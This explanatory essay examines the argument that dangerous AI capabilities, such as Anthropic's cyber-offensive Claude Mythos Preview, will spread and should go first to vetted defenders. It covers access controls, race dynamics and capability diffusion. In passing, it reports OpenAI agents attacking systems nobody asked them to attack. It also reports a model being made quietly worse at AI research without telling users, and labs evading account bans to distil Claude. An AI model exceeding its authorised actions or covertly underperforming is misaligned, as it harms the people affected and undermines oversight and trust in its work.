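# The argument that dangerous AI capability will spread and so should go first to trusted insiders

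## What the argument says and where it has been used

Some AI developers and governments argue that when a dangerous capability will soon reach everyone, vetted companies, agencies and researchers should get it first and use the time to prepare. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acted on this reasoning on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave about 50 organisations access through a scheme called Project Glasswing. The launch text, *Project Glasswing* (2026), justified the restriction on the grounds that AI was advancing so fast that such abilities would soon "proliferate", perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely.

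Eleven outside organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and could use it to scan both their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Partners were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

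The stated aim was defensive. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that a limited release would let defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models became broadly available. The scheme depends on this head start, but the launch text did not specify its length. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), from August, adds that the head start could also end if such a model reaches malicious actors before any general release.

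Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

### Weights, safeguards and zero-days

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Shevlane (2022) pointed out in *Structured Access* that such a file is both information that people can copy and share and a tool that they can use remotely without having a copy. The developer of a closed model keeps control of the weights and lets customers send requests through an interface. It can monitor requests, block some of them, close accounts, or withdraw a function that proves harmful. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, which users can then run on their own machines and retrain to remove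 its restrictions. The developer cannot recall it. Glasswing participants used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they did not need a copy of the weights.

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, running separate filters over the traffic to catch signs of an attack, and banning accounts. Filters and bans work only while the developer controls the model, and users of an open-weight model can train the refusals away. Safeguards can also differ between users, which lets a company offer one model as two products. In December 2026 the public can use Claude Fable 5.2 and vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On one benchmark of scientific work Fable scored 74.6%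 and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. Privileged access can therefore mean access to a model that nobody else may use, as with Mythos Preview in April, or to a version of a public model with fewer safeguards.

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maintainers do not know about and so have not fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls. Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could have used the flaw to crash it remotely. The same knowledge of such a flaw allows a maintainer to write a patch or an attacker to take down a firewall.

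A developer can only partly separate the helpful uses of this ability from the harmful ones. The research group Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which means working out how to take advantage of the flaw. An attacker needs to do both, while a defender can often manage with just the first. But defenders also want exploits, to check that a flaw is real or that a patch works. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview in these skills, and Carlini and colleagues report that the same general gains in coding and reasoning made it better at both patching and exploiting. The wording of a request is not much help either. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be the user's own code or that of an intended victim. If the request does not show which, the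 developer has to vet the person asking.

### The five steps

Anthropic's launch text is an announcement, and one has to pull the premises out of it. There are five.

1. The capability is dangerous. People who mean harm could do a great deal of it with such a model.
2. The capability will spread. Whatever its first holder does, other models will soon have it, and some of them will be open-weight or have poor safeguards.
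3. Those who get the capability early can use the interval to reduce the harm that its spread would otherwise do.
4. Those who get it early will not abuse it, and can keep it out of other hands until the interval is over.
5. Keeping everyone else out costs less than it saves.

If all five hold, trusted insiders should have the capability first. "Trusted insiders" means everyone allowed to use it before the public, including the developer.

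Step 2, the inevitability claim, distinguishes this argument from ordinary caution because it turns the model's danger into a reason to let some people use it now. If a dangerous capability were not going to spread, the natural choice would be to lock the model away, since every extra user adds some risk. Repairing old flaws would still have some value, because human attackers find them too, but it would be much less urgent. Locking the model away starts to look irresponsible only if somebody else is going to release the same capability, because defenders would then get it on the same day as attackers.

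Step 1 has good but limited support in the case of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that would normally contain such an attack, so these were not 181 ways into a real user's computer, but the increase from one model to the next is still very large.

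The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provides evidence from outside the company. The institute, a British government body that tests new models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed them all. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had got it inside the network, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. I think most readers will agree that this is enough for step 1, since many organisations run weakly defended systems. It does not show that the model could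 break into a well-defended bank or power grid.

Some security experts doubt how much such tools add, arguing that many of the flaws AI finds are neither new nor easy to exploit, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). This objection has less force against Mythos Preview than against earlier models. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and join those into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find them.

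A company also gains from calling its own product too dangerous to sell. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, acknowledged this on launch day but believed Anthropic anyway. He had traced the OpenBSD patch, dated 25 March, to code about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for moving data, who had noticed AI-written security reports improve from rubbish to real findings. Their testimony about the reports they received is useful because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's tests.

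Step 3 depends on the view that defenders need help for only a limited period, so a head start might be enough. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. Anthropic's researchers expect language models to become one too in the long run, after a difficult period.

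As for step 5, Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, so when Anthropic withheld it because of its cyber skills, it also withheld everything else the model could do. Defenders outside the scheme had to use public models. Carlini and colleagues advised them to start at once, because Opus 4.6 was already finding serious flaws almost everywhere the team looked. Capable public models make exclusion less harmful, but they also reduce the insiders' advantage in finding flaws. Willison, who was not a partner, called the delay a reasonable trade-off.

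### Other companies and other fields

The idea of controlling access is older than Glasswing. Under Shevlane's "structured access", a developer deploys an AI system but limits what users can do with it and prevents them from modifying or copying it to escape those limits. "Differential access", proposed in June 2025, means shaping access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

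OpenAI used the spread argument two months before Anthropic did. When it launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, OpenAI expected many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, to be broadly available soon, and it wanted defenders to have its most capable models first. A week after Glasswing, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was opening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who could verify their identity. It also introduced GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 that refuses fewer security requests.

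OpenAI presented this as a different philosophy. It did not think it right to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, according to Axios, that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. In its action plan later that month, OpenAI rejected restricting such systems to a limited group of approved partners, as Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reported. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because GPT‑5.4‑Cyber also went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Both companies accept that the capability is dangerous, that it will spread and that defenders should go first. They disagree about how many defenders can safely be given access.

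Anthropic also held back a whole model, while OpenAI kept selling its general model and gave insiders looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May: GPT‑5.5 with standard safeguards for everyone, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for specialised work such as authorised test break-ins. This first GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mostly gave its users permission to do more, and OpenAI did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT‑5.5.

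In biology, OpenAI restricted access to a model before it argued that the capability would spread. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), dated 16 April, offered a model for drug discovery and related research only to qualified organisations in the United States. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users. OpenAI cited the risk of biological misuse but did not yet claim that the capability would inevitably spread. In May the company added a programme for defenders, and *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists a firm that screens orders for synthetic DNA among the first participants. OpenAI made the claim about spread in June, in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It expected biological capabilities to keep spreading, and proposed to build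 the strongest defences with trusted partners before less responsible actors could use similar capabilities for harm.

Step 3 is harder to satisfy in biology than in software. A maintainer who has written a patch can send it to every user over the internet, even if many are slow to install it. A vaccine has to go through laboratories, trials and factories, and the June plan concedes that progress in biology depends on such physical things. Attackers also face physical obstacles, so this comparison does not show who gains from a delay. But a head start of a few months that might be long enough to repair a browser could easily be too short to produce a new medicine.

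## What "inevitable" has to mean for the argument to work

Evidence can settle part of the claim that dangerous AI capability will inevitably spread. But "inevitable" can mean several things, and in some of those senses the claim doesn't support giving the capability to trusted insiders first, whatever the evidence shows.

The claim that a capability will inevitably spread could mean that it will spread whatever its first holder does, or that it will spread whatever anybody does, governments included. The argument for trusted insiders needs only the first, weaker claim, that other companies would have built something like Mythos Preview even if Anthropic had locked its own model away. A law, a treaty or a shortage of chips might still have stopped those companies. Karpf (2026), a critic of the AI companies, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable",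 because regulation changes what the market rewards. He and Anthropic could both be right, since he is talking about what a society can do and Anthropic about what one company can do.

People slide easily from the weaker claim to the stronger one. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, gives examples. William Dally of NVIDIA told the senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described two options for his company. It could give people and institutions time to come to grips with the technology, or it could build a very powerful system in secret and drop it on the world all at once. He didn't include the option of not building the system. Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that attempts to pause or curb AI were unfeasible. But whether a pause is feasible depends partly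 on what the Senate does, so a senator can't treat the prediction as if it were about something beyond the Senate's influence.

### Spread to whom?

The argument also depends on who gets the capability next. Suppose that Anthropic has it and that the only other company to develop it is OpenAI, which also vets its users. The capability stays behind interfaces that the two companies monitor, and attackers still can't get it without fooling or robbing one of them, so defenders have no new deadline for repairing their software. The two companies should agree on rules of access, since otherwise customers turned away by one will try the other. Anthropic might lose business by holding back longer than OpenAI, but that doesn't give defenders such as hospitals a reason to update their software sooner.

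The next holder might instead be a developer or a state without the same commitments, which might use the capability for attacks or sell it with weak safeguards. Defenders would then have a reason to hurry, but the threat would come from particular attackers. A foreign intelligence service would presumably target ministries, defence contractors and power grids before a dentist's office, so the likely targets should get privileged access first. The service would also want to keep its capability secret, and then nobody else would know that the head start was over. Prevention is still possible in this case, because few organisations can build such a model and governments can bargain with them or deny them chips.

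If anyone can get the capability because somebody has published or leaked the weights, bargaining is hopeless. Every system is exposed, including those whose owners have never heard of Project Glasswing. Repairs then have to reach everyone, which is a reason to give early access to the people who maintain widely used software. The case for excluding the public also no longer holds, since a restriction that binds only law-abiding people does little good once criminals can download the same model. Only this kind of spread supports the argument as its advocates usually present it, in which the insiders' privilege is temporary and loses its purpose when the capability gets out.

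Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months mixes two of these cases. Anthropic was estimating when other companies will have such models, and said only that they might then release them without safeguards. Everyone else could get the capability much later than those companies, and good evidence about Google's next model is weak evidence about what a criminal gang will have. The gap could also be short, because a single open-weight release would be enough. Leicht and Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discuss a similar problem in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, where Leicht says that if even one major developer defects from a slowdown, almost as much risk remains. But whether an open-weight release happens depends on the decisions of a handful of companies. An advocate who calls it inevitable is predicting those decisions and ought to explain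 why nobody can change them.

### How long the delay has to be

The argument also needs spread to be delayed long enough for trusted insiders to use their head start, but not for decades. If the capability spreads immediately, insiders get no head start. If restriction can hold for decades, as governments have tried to make it do with nuclear weapons, then spread isn't inevitable in any sense that matters to policy, and prevention becomes an option.

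This middle position is coherent. People who hear that a hurricane will arrive in two days can't stop it, but they can board up their windows and leave. Two minutes' warning would be useless, and with thirty years' warning they would do better to build a sea wall.

A simple model shows what the position commits its advocates to. Let *T* be the head start in months and *H* the harm that the capability would do if it reached everyone with no preparation. Let *f(T)* be the share of that harm which defenders can prevent by working for *T* months. Excluding the public costs *c* per month in good uses that people have to forgo, and early access carries a risk *R* that an insider abuses the capability or lets it leak. Compared with releasing the model to everyone at once, the head start is worthwhile if

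*H · f(T) > c · T + R*

When *T* is zero, the left side is zero and the inequality fails. As *T* grows, *f(T)* rises but levels off, assuming defenders deal with the most urgent flaws first, while the loss from exclusion keeps growing. So the inequality can hold only over a middle range of *T*, and if *c* or *R* is large enough, it doesn't hold for any *T*.

The same head start could be ample for one group of defenders and nearly useless to another, depending on how fast they fix flaws. In an invented example, defenders who fix half of the remaining flaws every three months will have fixed about 21% after one month, 75% after six months and 94% after a year. If they take two years to fix each half, they will have fixed only about 16% after six months. The faster rate might be realistic for browsers that update themselves, and the slower one for old hospital equipment.

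Getting from "it will spread" to "we should have it first" therefore requires an estimate of how long the spread will take and how fast defenders work. This is a strength of the argument in one way, because researchers can measure both. It also means that inevitability matters less than it seems to. Someone who thinks spread is very likely within a year has nearly as good a case for early access as someone who thinks it is certain, and a much better case than someone who is certain of it but expects it next week.

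An advocate could argue that defenders should start now because nobody knows *T*. That is a good reason to begin repairs, which are useful whether or not the capability spreads, but a less convincing reason to keep everyone else out. If the capability never spreads, a restriction that lasts "until it spreads" makes a privilege that people accepted as temporary permanent by default. An advocate who can't estimate *T* should at least name in advance a date or an event that would end the restriction.

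### Does the prediction make itself true?

Critics object that the first holder helps determine *T*, which so far has been treated as a fact the holder can only estimate. Fisher (2025) argues in *Making AI Inevitable* that belief in AI's power to transform society creates competitive pressure to develop it first. If enough companies act on that belief, the capability arrives and spreads sooner than it otherwise would have, and the people who predicted this appear to have been right.

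The first holder of a capability can speed its spread just by showing that it is possible. In an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are tools of national strategic consequence. If so, Beijing has presumably seen the proof as well as Washington. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Liu Shaoshan, who directs embodied AI at the Shenzhen Institute, drew a similar conclusion from the way Amodei writes about AI. Liu argued that once people describe the technology as something that settles national security, an AI company stops being an ordinary company and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

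The first holder also trains people, and some of them leave. Amodei is one example. According to Lawfare, he left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. His departure led to another company at the frontier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". He defends Anthropic's position by describing a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers then pushes others to adopt them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but says it works best when the company is ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company which races to lead on safety induces others to race too. Since Amodei also says the method works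 to some extent for a company that is behind, Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic has to be ahead.

The objection has more force against building a model than against restricting one. By April, Mythos Preview already existed. Its skill at attacking software came from general gains in coding and reasoning that all the large developers were already pursuing, so they had little need of Anthropic's example. Silence might have slowed someone down a little, but Anthropic could not have recruited its partners and reported flaws to maintainers worldwide without the news leaking. A demonstration would matter more if nobody else were pursuing the capability.

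The usual reply about building is that one company's restraint changes little when several others are close behind. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier, and one in China. If the leader stops, the capability is delayed only until the next company reaches it. Anthropic has described its existence as a "calculated bet" based on similar reasoning. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it's better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier.

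This is a good answer when one company is asked to stop, but a poor one when all of them are asked to accept the same limit, because every company can give it. If they all do, together they cause the outcome that each treats as inevitable.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the head start. The closer the rivals are, the less the first company would achieve by holding back, but the less time defenders would have too. A company can't justify building the model by saying that its rivals are three weeks behind, then justify giving it to insiders first by saying that they are a year behind. Both claims could be true if other careful developers were three weeks behind and careless ones were a year behind. One company's restraint would then be nearly pointless, and defenders would have a year. But the careful companies would also be close to one another and well ahead of everyone else, which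 is about the best position from which to agree on a slowdown.

### The argument for building first

That reply belongs to the race argument, which concludes that "we" must be the first to build a capability that does not exist yet, since someone will build it. The access argument starts with a capability that already exists and concludes that defenders should have it first, since it will spread. A person can accept either argument without the other. For example, someone could think that Anthropic should never have trained Mythos Preview and still approve of Project Glasswing as the best use of a model that already existed.

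Another difference is that the head start in the access argument is supposed to end, and defenders use the time to make that end less harmful. The lead in the race argument has to last, because its purpose is to keep somebody else from getting ahead.

When Anthropic argues that somebody else will build advanced AI, it mainly means China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, said that decisions made now would determine whether advanced systems "are built in democracies with rule of law or in authoritarian states". Amodei (2026) made a similar argument in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also agreed with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, about the dangers of a Chinese lead, which Bessent had called America's "biggest risk" on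 AI (Seth, 2026).

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes two reasons from Amodei. The first is that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the same risks of losing control of AI that American companies are trying to avoid. The second is that if those projects kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he finds the rest of the argument more asserted than demonstrated. He asks what a country would lead in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories, and drones need minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as software. To him, the lead that matters is a specific ability that one side can exploit before the other catches up, such as launching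 cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or recover from. He also objects that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control but assumes that China's AI will obey the Chinese state. This objection is easier to answer than the question of what the lead consists of, because Amodei presents the two outcomes as alternatives, in which China either loses control of its systems or keeps control and uses them.

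A country could believe that an AI lead would be decisive and still have reason not to race. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from much the same belief and conclude that a bid for dominance would be dangerous. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn its lead into a permanent geopolitical advantage. They call this situation Mutually Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it could be stable with the right measures. If they are right, a country that stays roughly level is safer than one about to pull away. Bauschard similarly says that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its time to act was running out.

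Advocates of the race also assume that policy can affect how fast a capability spreads. Anthropic, in a paper about where the United States and China might stand in 2028, credits chip export controls with helping to preserve the democracies' lead in computing power, and says the main task is to avoid squandering that lead. This is hard to combine with the view that capabilities spread whatever anyone does, but it fits well with the view that they spread eventually and governments can affect when.

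The access argument doesn't imply the race argument, but it comes to depend on the race argument when it is applied repeatedly. Defenders got Mythos Preview first because a company that wanted to help them built it first. For defenders to get each later dangerous capability first, such a company has to keep building them first.

### Choosing the pace without being able to stop

In January 2026 Amodei called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. By September he was arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said he had changed his position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits with government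 support, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states as far as they can. In November he also proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Yet in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

These claims are consistent if one accepts his race argument. According to Bauschard, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China. American companies can then give up some of that lead to work on safety, so they can choose their pace within limits, but a halt would eventually use up all of it.

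But defenders rely on the same lead. Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead and slow down by *d* months, while Chinese projects carry on as before. The lead falls to *L − d*, and so does the head start that American defenders would have over those projects with the next dangerous capability. At Amodei's limit, where *d* equals *L*, they would have none. That is the worst case, and the loss could be smaller for two reasons. Defenders could use a finished model during its waiting period, because the proposed rule only bars the company from using it to build better ones. And if Chinese developers partly follow American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too.

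"Infeasible" is also less absolute than it sounds. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so he must mean that a halt is infeasible for the world, not for his company. But limiting the pace faces many of the same obstacles as a halt. Companies must agree to the limit, somebody must check that they comply, and a defector gains from breaking it. Leicht and Singer point out that the science of verification is still young and that a slowdown might conflict with antitrust law. A complete halt is harder because it gives companies more reason to cheat and lasts longer, but the difference is one of degree. Evaluators who could confirm that a company had slowed down could also help confirm that it had stopped.

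In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects Amodei's conclusion. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Much of their disagreement is about how long safety will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the American lead might provide most of the time needed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than that lead, in which case the United States could not slow down enough by acting alone.

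Lifland also estimates how much delay the proposed measures would cause. In his group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027, applied to every improvement in AI models, delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day period that Anthropic has agreed to try would cause delays of about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, but they suggest that the pace Amodei has so far proposed is not very different from the one he would get anyway.

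Any slower pace depends on China, whose first response was hostile. Its foreign ministry dismissed the September essay as "fearmongering". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while asking Washington to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead. A government may well hesitate to slow down at the request of people who say they intend to stay ahead of it. Singer suspects that Beijing's position reflects current US-China relations and could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If that happened, Amodei would lose one of his main reasons for calling a halt infeasible.

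## How a capability gets from one laboratory to everyone else

How soon China or anyone else could match a leading American model depends on how they do it. A follower can develop the capability independently, learn the methods from papers or from people who change jobs, wait until training gets cheaper, train on the leader's outputs, steal the leader's weights, or download published weights. The cost ranges from billions of dollars to almost nothing, and a developer who restricts access to a model has no influence over several of these channels.

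### Rediscovery, papers and people

A company that rediscovers a capability learns nothing from the first developer except, perhaps, that the capability is possible. It has to pay for chips, researchers and failed experiments. Few companies can afford this, but those that can have models of similar capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so a gap of 0.2 units is between four and five months of progress.

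In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 both showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that the AI Security Institute had seen since it began testing in 2023, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anthropic could not stop a second laboratory from making a comparable advance in the same month by keeping its own model from the public. Secrecy does little to prevent separate laboratories from making similar advances, though a shortage of chips does more.

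Published methods let a follower skip some of the failed experiments, but the follower still has to pay for the training run. Leading companies also publish much less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT‑2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT‑4 in 2023. They think advances in efficiency now spread mainly through employees who switch companies. An engineer who brings no documents may still know which ideas worked, and that can save the new employer months of computing time.

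A leading laboratory may also help its rivals by selling them a model that is good at AI research. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In June 2026 the company announced that it would also make Claude Fable 5 less effective at such work, without telling the user (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

### Falling training cost

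A follower that can't afford to train a model today can wait for the price to fall. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. The price fell partly because chips improved, doubling the computing power a dollar buys about every two years. Researchers also found algorithms that reduce the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) needed for training. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

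Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of improving efficiency in AI training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more organisations can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which benefits the richest developers too. In their example, a large company is the first to train a model with some "Capability X". Later a medium-sized company can do it, and eventually an individual. By then the same improvements have enabled the large company to train models with capabilities well beyond X.

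Ho and colleagues estimate that a developer who used the same amount of compute every year would still gain about 0.3 units of capability a year from better algorithms, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. The leaders gain 0.55 because they also keep buying more compute. A follower with constant compute therefore eventually matches what the leaders could do last year but falls further behind what they can do now. Amodei described the same pattern to ChinaTalk in early 2025, when many people thought the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap model showed that the leaders had wasted their money. He said costs usually fall roughly fourfold a year and thought DeepSeek was on that curve, while the leading companies were spending more and more to train better models.

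The performance effect matters to the case for trusted insiders because it gives defenders an advantage that outlasts the head start. When attackers get Capability X, defenders may have a better model, which could find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with the weaker one. Pilz and colleagues suggest this use but doubt it would work everywhere. Even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks where performance hits a ceiling, because followers keep catching up after the leaders stop improving.

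One can estimate how long the access effect takes. Suppose the first developer spends *C* on training, a follower can spend *B*, and the cost of matching the model falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years the cost is *C/gᵗ*. The follower can afford it once this equals *B*, which happens when

*t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)*

In an illustrative case, *C* is $1 billion and *B* is $100 million. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for *g* is 6, so the follower waits ln(10)/ln(6) = 2.30/1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. With a budget of $10 million, it would wait about 31 months.

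The factor of 6 is much less certain than this arithmetic. Ho and colleagues model capability as *k* · ln(compute) + *b*, where *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ in size. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the three families gave quite different values of *k*, and the full range for *g* is 1 to 50. The follower in the example would wait seven months at 50 and forever at 1. For the models with the best algorithms, whether or not these were the most capable, Ho and colleagues got a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40. A factor of 9 cuts the wait to just under 13 months.

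*g* may also differ between followers. Some algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in one 100,000 times larger. A company with a tenth of the leader's budget might get most of that gain, but a hobbyist would get little of it. Followers also benefit only from the algorithms they know about, and the leaders increasingly keep theirs secret.

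On the other hand, Ho and colleagues counted operations, not dollars, so cheaper chips would shorten the wait further. If the computing power that a dollar buys still doubles every two years, the factor of 6 becomes about 8.5 and the wait falls from 15 months to 13. A follower whose budget doubles every year would wait only 11 months, even without cheaper chips. Progress may also have sped up since their study. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text from the company's own code. Since February 2026, this error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so this doesn't mean *g* is seven times higher, but it does suggest that 6 may be out of date.

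### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A lab that is behind can use it to gain part of a stronger model's ability, such as how that model uses tools or works through a problem. The lab pays for access to the stronger model, for accounts that hide the lab's identity, and for its own training run. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to others distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China.

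Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories used resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

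The campaigns then grew. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September it attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. Also in September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models.

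These numbers show how hard the companies tried, but it is much less clear how much they gained. Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. Its logs give it reasons to think so that others can't check, but it also competes with these laboratories. It has long supported export controls on chips and uses distillation as an argument for them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

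Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written by a developer of open models in response to Anthropic's February post, gives the best available estimate of how useful the data was. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns would have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, far more than the 20 billion used in a comparable stage of training for Olmo 3, an open model the author worked on. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model.

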